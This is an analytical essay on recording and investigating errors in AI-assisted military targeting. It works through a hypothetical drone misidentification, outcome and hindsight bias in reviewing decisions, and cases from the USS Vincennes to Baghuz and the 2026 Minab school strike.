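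The sources also said that the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender after staff checked a random sample of several hundred targets by hand and found 90% correctly linked to Hamas. At that error rate, an officer who caught half the errors would have rejected one target in twenty, or at least one on most days. The sample was a sensible test, but its result held only for the threshold in use at the time. The senior officer said that when targets ran short, the army attacked at a lower threshold, which would probably have raised the error rate.

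The IDF rejects this account. In its statement to the Guardian, archived by the AI Incident Database as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It also says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and the harm to civilians.

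Both accounts may be partly true. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that the IDF is describing how the process should work, while the officers are describing how it did work. He notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure, but that is weak evidence for the figure because the IDF's statement rejects the officers' general account.

Elliott also tries to infer haste from the army's own figures. The army announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, and finds it implausible that they could have reviewed so many targets diligently. But his figures allow each lawyer almost 17 minutes per target, so unlike the Cigna count, they do not rule out a review. In a reply below the article, Cox, a former military lawyer, objects that not every target file needs a lawyer's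 review, and urges caution about unnamed sources.

More witnesses have since come forward in a documentary that draws on 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). The army maintains that trained people make the decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*. The additional witnesses make the officers' account more credible, but outsiders still cannot check it without full access to the army's systems, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out. A log of when each officer opened a target, what he listened to and whether he looked at the raw intelligence would settle much of the dispute.

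Investigators would need to read such a log as a whole. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion article that accuses Israel of genocide, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that a human signature shows very little when officers approve targets in seconds, and that strikes that each look defensible can together kill on an enormous scale. His point about records holds whether or not one accepts the accusation. An officer might approve one target in 20 seconds because the case was clear and he already knew it well, but that could not explain a month in which he approved a thousand targets, rejected none and never opened the underlying intelligence.

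### A legal minimum of five seconds

If very short response times rule out review, the law could set a minimum. In April 2026, the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum if the mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

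ARI bases the number largely on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars grasp a traffic situation. Drivers given less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of it. Their understanding improved noticeably up to about seven seconds, and more slowly after that. The study is reasonable evidence of how fast people take in a scene, but judging whether a target is lawful is a different task.

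The proposal is also hard to reconcile with ARI's own argument that an operator who has ten seconds or less cannot process a recommendation and override it, which would make five seconds too short. ARI's main example is the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one case the operator had less than ten seconds. But the Patriot is a defensive system for which seconds matter, so it might well be exempt.

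ARI acknowledges that time is necessary but not sufficient, and calls five seconds the shortest workable minimum. A person can read about 21 words in that time. Operator B's nine seconds and the Lavender officer's 20 seconds would both have met the minimum. The rule might not apply to Lavender, since it covers autonomous engagements and not lists of targets that people approve. The rule would mainly stop designers from giving operators only a second or two to object. ARI's better argument is that a minimum would make fully autonomous attacks an exception that someone has to justify.

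A minimum review time also makes the log less informative. An approval after two seconds is a warning sign, but if the software locks the approve button for five seconds, that sign disappears, and operators can wait out the timer. The software should therefore record early attempts to press the button and what the operator opened while the button was locked.

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro argues that a last-moment override is the least reliable safeguard, because an operator under pressure has no more information than the system and less capacity to process it. He wants commanders and designers to decide in advance how to weigh missed threats against harm to civilians, and operators to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong. If operators have no more information than the system, extra seconds will do little to raise c. But operators sometimes know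 something the system does not, and in those cases a few extra seconds could save lives.

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose mandatory human checkpoints at set levels of escalation, with logs that others can audit and more human involvement where the risk is higher. They do not say where to set the levels, but a checkpoint can require a specific check, such as a camera image whenever the identity data is more than a month old. That rule would have applied to the survey drone, and the log would show whether Operator B had followed it.

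## Reconstructing an error and dividing responsibility

Anyone who investigates the attack on the survey drone knows from the start that it was a mistake and that Operator B approved it, so it is tempting to begin with her. A sound procedure leaves the judgement of her conduct until last:

1. Freeze the records, including those on the vendor's servers.
2. Align the clocks.
3. Build one timeline from all the sources.
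4. Mark what each person could see at each moment.
5. Find the points where a different act would have changed the outcome.
6. Replay the system with one thing changed.
7. Interview the people involved.
8. Judge their conduct.

Freezing the logs is urgent because many recorders overwrite old data. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight data recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds. The drone log lists a clock error below 0.1 seconds, which the investigator can check against any event that two devices recorded, such as the interceptor's launch.

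### One timeline

| When | Event | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Last check of the drone register copy | Whoever maintains the copy |
| 14 September 2026 | System manager approves a lower alert threshold, 0.85 instead of 0.90 | The system manager; no notice to crews on file |
| 16 September, 14:02:10 | System scores the track 0.87 for hostile and 0.09 for civilian drone | Operator B, but only the 0.87 |
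| 14:02:12 | Warning that the identity data are 14 months old | Operator B, until she dismisses it two seconds later |
| 14:02:19 | Operator B approves the attack | Operator B; her standing order does not require her to ask anyone |
| 17 September | Staff identify a civilian survey drone | Nobody at the time of the attack |

The first two events happened before the alert, so a timeline that started at 14:02:10 would include only one person, and she would probably get all the blame. The last column helps keep later knowledge out of the judgement, since it would be unfair to judge Operator B by a score that her screen did not display.

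The table also suggests where a different act might have changed the outcome. Someone could have updated the register, kept the old threshold, told the crews about the new one, displayed the civilian score or requested a visual check.

### Replaying the decision with one thing changed

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader of a finished record cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it, so investigators need to rerun the system with the suspected cause removed. Intuition is a poor substitute for this test, especially when the result comes late. In the experiment reported in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), people made a series of decisions with advice from several AI agents and saw the outcome only afterwards.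 They often failed to identify which decisions had led to a poor result and struggled to tell which agent's advice to adjust.

The investigator should first replay the decision without changing anything. If the archived track, register, classifier and threshold do not reproduce the score of 0.87, something is missing from the archive and later comparisons will be unreliable. The investigator must compare this replay with the original log, because several replays can agree with each other and all be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a test environment for AI agents, five times each. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when the tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers.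 Once the researchers saved that too, every state matched. The final results were the same throughout, so checking only the results would have missed the problem.

In the second replay, the investigator puts the threshold back to 0.90, and the score of 0.87 no longer raises an alert. The alert therefore depended on the update, but the update may still have been reasonable. The manager presumably approved it to catch more real attacks, so the investigator should also test the old threshold on data from the hostile drones of recent months. If the system would have missed three of them at that threshold, the manager made a trade-off that many people would defend.

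The third replay returns to 0.85 and replaces the old register with the official version of 16 September. If the drone's owner registered it in August, the hostile score might fall to 0.30, which would make the old copy a cause of the error. If the owner never registered it, the score will not change, and the old register would be a failing that did not contribute to this error.

Changing one thing at a time can wrongly clear everyone. Suppose the developer also trained the classifier on too few survey drones. A current register or a better classifier alone lowers the score to 0.86, while both together lower it to 0.40. Neither change alone prevents the alert, so someone testing them separately would conclude that neither failing mattered. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for auditing groups of AI agents, handles such cases by changing the pair together and assigning each failing half of the causal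 responsibility. This equal split is a convention for dividing causation, and blame also depends on what each party knew and could do.

If the system contains a language model, the replay needs a control, because a second attempt may succeed by luck. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether 13 models could rescue another agent's failed run by changing one action. The agent continued five times from the changed action and five times from the original, and only the difference in success counted. The best model gained 51 points. The control was necessary because 16 of the 78 failed runs the researchers first considered had succeeded in at least two of five restarts with nothing changed.

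Canale and Soulis also cite a finding about older benchmarks, in which people or models had labelled the step that caused each failure. Always naming the last step matched those labels 67% to 96% of the time. Yet when they forced a strong model to intervene at the last step, it scored 17 points lower than when it could choose the step. In a human-AI team, the last step is usually the operator's approval. A visual check at 14:02:12 might well have saved the drone, but an error can begin before the step where someone could have stopped it.

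### Interviewing people with the timeline at hand

The investigator has to ask Operator B what she understood, and can use the timeline to ask more precise questions. She would find it harder to answer with a vague, general defence if asked, "You closed the warning at 14:02:14. What did you take it to mean?" than if asked, "Did you check the drone's identity?"

There is a case for interviewing people before examining the log. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot accident staged with volunteers, in which the investigators interviewed everyone first. People who have not seen the log cannot adjust their accounts to fit it, and an investigator who has read it may ask leading questions. A reasonable compromise is to take a short, uninterrupted account from each person on the first day and hold the full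 interview once the timeline exists.

Devitt's interview questions suit the second conversation. They cover how responsible, free and capable the person felt at each point in the decision, and how the person determined "who or what system was responsible at various decision points". The investigator can ask them about each logged time. If Operator B felt free to request a visual check at 14:02:12 but not at 14:02:19, something changed in those seven seconds. She might explain that commanders reprimand crews who delay, which would not appear in the log.

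An operator's answers about an error are better evidence about her working conditions than about fault. Devitt warns that some operators feel too little responsibility for what they do with a machine, while others take on more than their role justifies. An operator who says the error was all her fault may therefore be wrong.

The investigator also needs to find out who set the pace. Operator B approved the attack with 21 seconds left, which looks hasty, but crews who have trained for months to approve within ten seconds will do so however much time is left. If her colleagues are just as quick, the pace probably comes from training, orders or the design of the screen. The investigator needs to check the deadline too, by recalculating the system's estimate from the radar track, because a survey drone flying back and forth over a field may never have been heading for the base.

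### How responsibility spreads

| Party | What the log shows | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | The register copy was 14 months old | Who had the duty to update it, and whether anyone had asked for an update |
| Developer | The screen recommended an attack and omitted the civilian score | Whether the army had specified that display |
| System manager | Approved the lower threshold two days earlier | Why, after what tests, and whether anyone told the crews orally |
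| Commander | A standing order let operators attack without further approval | Whether the commander knew about the old data and the new threshold |
| Operator B | Dismissed the warning, did not open the identity page, approved after nine seconds | What she understood, and what her training had taught her to do |

The dismissed warning is the strongest evidence against Operator B, because it shows that she had been told the data was old. But every alert relied on the same copy of the register, so the same warning had presumably appeared with every alert for months. A count of earlier warnings would show whether it had. If it had, the warning gave her no more reason to doubt this alert than any other, and the people who could have updated the register had ignored the problem all that time.

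*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to operating AI programming systems, distinguishes a software component that merely passed on bad information from one that had both the information needed to reject it and the responsibility to do so. A checker that could have caught outdated information should not be blamed for missing it unless it was assigned to look for it. The same rule works for people, so Operator B's share of the responsibility depends on her orders. If they required a visual check whenever identity data were old, more of the responsibility is hers, because she had the notice and the option on her screen and probably had the time. If they didn't, more of it lies with whoever wrote them.

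The system manager looks harder to excuse because the manager knew about the change, had two days to announce it and was under no threat from a drone. Even so, a notice might not have changed what Operator B did, and no replay can show whether it would have.

### Tests of responsibility

The questions in an inquiry already cover most of the ethical tests (knowledge, control and the capacity to act). The remaining test is whether the person could have foreseen the harm. Devitt distinguishes a reckless person, who can foresee harm and does nothing to prevent it, from a negligent person, who does not consider probable harm. Ignorance is an excuse unless the person kept herself ignorant. Operator B was reckless if she realised that the drone might be civilian and approved the attack anyway, and at most negligent if the possibility never occurred to her, but the log would be the same in both cases.

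To prove negligence in civil law, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and that breaching it caused damage. The standard is ordinary competence. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports a mock trial in which the organisers told participants that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances. Operator B would be compared with a trained operator who had the same screen and the same thirty seconds. An investigator could show the alert to ten such operators in a simulator without telling them the outcome. If eight approve the attack, Operator B hardly fell below the ordinary standard, and the army has a problem with its training or its software. Courts often refuse to hear negligence claims about combat, so this test matters more in hospitals.

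People apply the standard differently depending on the process they see. In the mock trial, a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Among participants who learned that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the flag in view, 75% sided with the patient. The share was 53% among those who learned that the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then with it, and had missed the bleed both times. A record of an independent first reading may therefore protect a radiologist even if that reading was careless.

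Commanders may also be responsible under international criminal law. The statute of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia holds them responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The statute of the International Criminal Court uses "should have known" instead of "had reason to know", which lawyers generally read as stricter on commanders. Logs could make either standard easier to prove, since a commander who receives monthly counts of wrongful attacks will struggle to claim ignorance. But both rules require a crime by a subordinate, and an honest mistake about a drone is unlikely to be one. The commander may still have failed ethically. Devitt cites Miller's argument that a responsible commander must understand the capabilities and limitations of the weapons used, which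 in this case would include the age of the register.

### Judging a decision when the outcome is known

People who judge a recorded decision usually know how it turned out, and this can bias them. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it. Hindsight bias is the belief that one would have predicted the result.

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) gave 692 people a case about a man with heart disease. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. Either he or his physician decided to go ahead. Some participants read that the operation succeeded and others that it failed. Those who read that it failed rated the decision lower, by 0.77 standard deviations in one version of the case and 1.1 in the other. Among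 participants who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64, though with a wide margin of error.

Experts also judge the same care or reasoning more harshly when the outcome is worse. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases that had gone wrong. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Ratings of "appropriate" fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers made a temporary injury permanent. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors scored identical reasoning on a 10-point scale where 5 or less meant insufficient. They gave it an average of 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

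*Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect on ratings. The study showed 212 people three hospital incidents, each with the findings of an investigation, and varied what happened to the patient. The average rating of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 out of 5 when there was little or no harm to 3.25 when the patient died. The share of patient-safety experts who chose a punitive recommendation rose from 15% to 24%, but this was an increase from only six people to ten. Professional experience may even make some errors worse. *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators* (MacLean and Dror, 2023) found that professional investigators were more inclined than students to blame a person rather than the circumstances, and wrongly believed that they were objective.

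Taking the outcome into account is sometimes rational. If a judge does not know what an operator saw, a death is some evidence that there were danger signs to notice. A good log largely removes this justification, because the judge can see from it what the signs were.

The most direct remedy is to withhold the outcome from the people who judge conduct. The team that builds the timeline has to know it, but a separate panel could receive the record only up to 14:02:19, mixed with records of other alerts, including some correct attacks. HealthDay's *Blinded Radiologists, Expert Witnesses Differ in Conclusions* describes a study that used a similar method. Expert witnesses in a lawsuit had identified three findings on a scan as critical. Of 31 radiologists who read the scan without knowing about the lawsuit or the patient's outcome, 19 saw one of the findings and none saw the other two. Thirty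 of them found everything in another major trauma case, so carelessness alone does not explain what they missed.

Lea and colleagues list blinding among the methods that researchers still need to test, so its benefit in a full inquiry is uncertain. Asking investigators to be careful seems to achieve less. In *Investigating Workplace Investigators*, MacLean and Schael had some participants separate facts from opinions in a witness statement before judging it. These participants mistook fewer opinions for facts, but their judgements about the cause did not improve.

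How investigators present the log also matters. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to excuse a missed abnormality once someone has pointed it out and even jurors can see it. For the same reason, investigators should not highlight the old-data warning in red until the panel has seen the screen as it originally appeared. The panel should first watch the recording at normal speed, because nine seconds will seem longer if a presenter pauses to explain each one. The evidence on slow motion is mixed. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, football referees chose harsher penalties for high-impact tackles when they watched in slow motion. But *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced* found no significant effect on how intentional elite officials thought an action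 was. Playing the recording at full speed first avoids the risk and takes little effort.

An animation of the drone's flight with the word "civilian" above it would be a bad way to begin the reconstruction, because nobody in the crew had that view. Conklin (2022) argues in a law review article that computer-animated accident reconstructions probably increase jurors' hindsight bias.

### Testing the log with a staged error

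An organisation can find out before deployment whether its log would support such an inquiry. The exoskeleton experiment by Winfield and colleagues is close to a model for this kind of test. A volunteer playing a warehouse worker wore a powered frame that helped him lift boxes. In the script, he scuffled with a colleague, who fell, and later a box dropped on his face. The investigators had not watched any of this. Every value in the log fell to zero, so they could establish with high confidence that the frame had lost power as he lifted the box. They could not establish whether he had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement at that moment, but it lacked the muscle sensor readings because of an unplanned fault.

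Those investigators could also question witnesses, but a stricter test would allow only the log. Staff might run an exercise in which they stage five errors with different causes: an outdated register, an unannounced change of threshold, a hidden alternative, a missing alert and a slow clock. For each error, investigators who were not present try to answer the six questions of an inquiry, from what the team knew to what would have happened otherwise. The staff who planned the errors then mark the 30 answers as right, wrong or "cannot tell".

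Wrong answers are more worrying than gaps, because an investigator who is confidently wrong may not look for other evidence. There is no accepted pass mark, but it seems reasonable to require full marks on what the screen displayed and when, since software can record both exactly, and to accept some gaps in the answers about what people knew. Each failed question points to a field that the designer should add or repair, and the organisation should repeat the test after any major update.

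At least one staged error should have a cause that the log could not contain, such as a phone call in which the commander tells the crew to approve alerts faster. When asked who set the pace, investigators should then answer that they cannot tell. If they blame the operator instead, they need more training in reading logs, and adding fields will not help.

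## What records showed after military errors

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner its crew had mistaken for a fighter jet. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, but the ship's computers had recorded it climbing.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and the ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. Several of them said it had been descending towards the ship and gaining speed. The Pentagon told reporters the same day that it had been descending.

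The ship's combat system, Aegis, stored its radar data on tape. A Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with the crew's statements. It found that the airliner had climbed continuously since take-off, inside its assigned airway, while transmitting a civilian identification code. Data from the USS Sides, another American ship nearby, matched the tapes. The Pentagon released a censored version of Fogarty's report on 19 August, less than seven weeks after the attack.

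The tapes showed what the aircraft did, but not why trained people had reported the opposite. Investigators could only suggest stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data. Once someone had called the aircraft an F-14, others probably interpreted what they saw as an attack. One crew member also reported a military identification code. Investigators thought the signal had probably come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because his equipment was still set to the airport's position.

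Some later analysts suspect a further mix-up over track numbers. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number went to a different aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have seen that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. Testing this theory would require a record of which number each person entered and what the display then showed, as well as the radar data.

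The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the captain had acted prudently on the information he received. He had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The inquiry recommended no disciplinary action and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly over a battle.

The display still had a serious weakness, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a small display, so someone had to compare successive numbers during a gunfight to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended adding altitude to the large screens.

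Without the tapes, the crew's account might well have stood, since several witnesses agreed on it.

### Baghuz, 2019

The next case involved a dispute over the log itself. On 18 March 2019 an American jet dropped three bombs on a crowd at Baghuz, the last village that the Islamic State group held in Syria. A special operations task force had called in the strike as self-defence, saying that allied Syrian fighters were under attack. Strikes labelled as self-defence could skip much of the usual vetting.

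An Air Force lawyer who was on duty that day ordered the units involved to keep the video and other evidence. He later told Senate staff that the task force had falsified entries in its strike log to cover up what it was doing. The public learned of his accusation in November 2021, more than two and a half years after the strike, when the journalists Dave Philipps and Eric Schmitt published an investigation. The military said at that point that the bombs had killed about 80 people: 16 fighters, four civilians and about 60 others it could not classify.

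General Michael Garrett reviewed the case for the Pentagon, which published a summary in May 2022. He found that the strike had killed 52 fighters and four civilians and wounded 15 other civilians. He concluded that the commander on the ground had not broken the law of war, although some of the information the commander relied on proved inaccurate. Garrett also found that several levels of command had failed to follow reporting rules, which delayed the reports and gave the impression that the military was not taking the deaths seriously. He found no malicious intent.

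Critics objected that the military had investigated itself, that nobody would be punished and that the full review stayed classified. The review counted 52 of the dead as fighters, 51 of them men and one a child, and four as civilians, a woman and three children. These figures are open to doubt because they include no adult man among the civilians, and outsiders could not check how the review had decided who was a fighter.

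A hash chain would have shown any later changes to the log, but not whether the "self-defence" label was originally true. Investigators could test that label only against something the task force did not write, such as the drone video. If an independent custodian had received the log and the video in March 2019, the lawyer's accusation would have been much easier to prove or dismiss.

### The school in Minab, 2026

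On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the time at around 10:45 a.m. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, according to Just Security, and the United States is the only country in the war known to have them. The school stood on the same block as a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence separating the two was built sometime between 2013 and 2016.

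Most of the evidence about what went wrong comes from unnamed officials, and some of it is second-hand. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* is Cohen's July 2026 article for CNN. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, and Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September. Erfan's newsletter is partisan, and its headline overstates the findings it reports, which list reliance on AI as one of three failures.

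Counts of the dead differ. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists with dozens of names and immediately matched some of them to details on body bags and caskets, but this is far from a full independent count.

| Reported deaths | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|
| 168 children and 14 adults | Iranian state media, quoted by Cohen |
| At least 175 people | Iranian authorities, cited by Human Rights Watch |
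| More than 150 people, at least 123 of them children | Bloomberg's investigation, summarised by Erfan |
| About 120 children | Los Angeles Times, summarised by The Decoder |

The American military had enough information to avoid the strike. Some of it was in the wrong system, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about the rest. Other checks may never have been done, and the results of the inquiry are not public.

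### Recorded but not connected

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site in Minab had changed and noted the change in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database.

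The target database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When Bloomberg asked about these problems, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs both databases, did not address them directly and referred to the thorough work of its analysts.

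By then, there was clear evidence that the site was a school. Erfan describes a 2018 commercial satellite image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Albergotti (2026) notes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

The 2019 note shows that someone knew about the school, but an investigator who looked only at the target database would find a military site and conclude that nobody did. The note also protects the analyst, who might otherwise have become a suspect. To find such notes, investigators have to search every system that held information about a place, including those the operators could not see. Designers can help by giving each site one identifier across all systems. A note filed under that identifier could then at least prompt a question when someone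 next proposed the site as a target.

### Seen and dismissed

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's finding, based on three sources, that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Two of the sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

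If they are right, the case against the commanders is stronger than the one against Operator B in the drone example. She had thirty seconds and one crew's authority, while the commanders had authority over the campaign and presumably could have left a doubtful site off the first day's list. The warnings also make it harder for the commanders to claim they didn't know.

But the reports leave out details that an inquiry would need, such as whether a commander dismissed a warning about this particular site or approved a long list on which hundreds of entries carried the same warning. Approving the list would be careless in a different way, because it would mean that someone had decided to accept old data in general. A log should record whether someone dismissed each warning individually or as part of a batch, and who gave the order.

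The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That figure does not measure review time, since planners had compiled many of the targets long before and several people could work at once, but it suggests that skipping a recheck was tempting. According to The New Arab, analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began, so commanders who heeded every warning would have had fewer targets to hit.

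The law of war limits how far that excuses them. Human Rights Watch explains that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Whether a recheck was feasible depends on how long it would have taken, how many sites needed one and whether anything required an attack on this site that morning. The platform's records could show much of this.

### Never recorded

Some records may not exist because nobody carried out the check that would have produced them. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff confirm that the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command, which ran the campaign, reviewed its targets beforehand, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started vetting them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign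 would be unthinkable.

No specialist in protecting civilians reviewed the site, according to Erfan. The Pentagon had cut its staff for this work by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Strike logs rarely record staffing decisions, but an inquiry should examine them for the same reason it should examine Uber's decision to put one person instead of two in each test car.

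The log should record when a check was not made. If vetting is optional, the software can require a commander to choose "vetted" or "not vetted" before approving a target, which takes perhaps a second. Investigators would then know on the first day whether the target had been vetted.

The review after the strike was also incomplete. The military assesses damage in three stages, and analysts finished the first two within a week. Their findings indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, the DIA normally examines all the relevant images and other intelligence to understand more fully what happened. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which his sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike.

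An American official told Cohen that the third stage, the DIA's analysis, could not run alongside the Pentagon's independent investigation, which was meant to replace it. The objection has some merit, because Centcom officers had reportedly set the target's coordinates using outdated DIA data, and the agency would have been reviewing a failure that was partly its own. One of Cohen's sources replied that both could have gone ahead, because the DIA's analysis would not have decided who was at fault and investigators could have used it as evidence.

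The sources suspected a political motive. A year earlier, a third-stage DIA assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. These events make the suspicion plausible but do not prove it. Whatever the motive, the analysis did not exist in July, and no later demand for disclosure could produce what analysts would have written in March.

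### Recorded but withheld

The independent investigators interviewed people involved in the strike. According to Cohen, Centcom "locked down" the interviewees' accounts and let only a handful of officers read them. Centcom received the investigators' report in April. An official said the delay since then was because the failures went back years and needed further examination.

Commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used the findings to avoid repeating the error. Centcom could have sent its units a one-page warning about old target data without naming anyone. Keeping interviews confidential can be sensible, but restricting everything to a few officers made the interviews much less useful for improving safety.

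The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that, more than 120 days after the strike, the government had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings, though an official said the military had evidence almost immediately. Asked whether he would release the findings, Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." He said old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but also suggested, without evidence, that images of missile fragments could be AI-generated.

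In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. A Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. The Pentagon had published its inquiry into the Vincennes incident in less than seven weeks, although that report also embarrassed the military and contradicted its first public statement.

### Whether AI was at fault

The argument centres on Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them. The platform included Anthropic's language model Claude. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

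Albergotti argues that people were to blame. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign told him that the base in Minab was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades and military lawyers had scrutinised. In his account, people missed the changes in the satellite images or failed to enter them. He argues that AI would have been less likely to make this error because it can compare far more images and documents than a human team can. He says the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, not to recheck fixed ones.

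His article appeared in March, before the reports about bypassed warnings and about what staff expected of Maven. He wrote that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target, but they did have a reason if the platform was warning them that the information was old.

The evidence for the other view comes from how people worked with the software. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and that some Centcom staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, which it did not do. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

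The two views are compatible. No public evidence shows that an AI model mistook the school for a base, and the wrong label was years older than the campaign. But staff who assume that unflagged data is sound are showing automation bias, and the people who trained them and designed the screen share responsibility for that. Fairly ordinary records would settle how much, by showing what the screen displayed for this site, what staff were promised in training, and whether the contract required a check on old data. Palantir's reply is a fair defence if the contract did not require one, unless its staff knew that operators were relying on a check that didn't exist.

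Displaying "Age of intelligence: not checked by this software" next to each target could have prevented the misunderstanding. Nobody could then have reasonably taken the lack of a warning as approval, and the log would show that the operator had been told the age was not checked.

Retired General Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the software, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He told Albergotti that people may come to rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review.

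### What changed afterwards

Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for factors that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people missed. Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that led to the strike. The additions suggest that such a check was technically possible, but they are weak evidence of fault. American courts generally don't accept later repairs as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise put off making them.

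The Pentagon has also announced an initiative on AI agents, and some targeting experts hope for automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps. Such comparisons would probably have identified the school, but they would also add warnings to a platform whose warnings commanders had reportedly bypassed. Better detection does not make vetting mandatory or require anyone to stop a strike when the software finds a problem.

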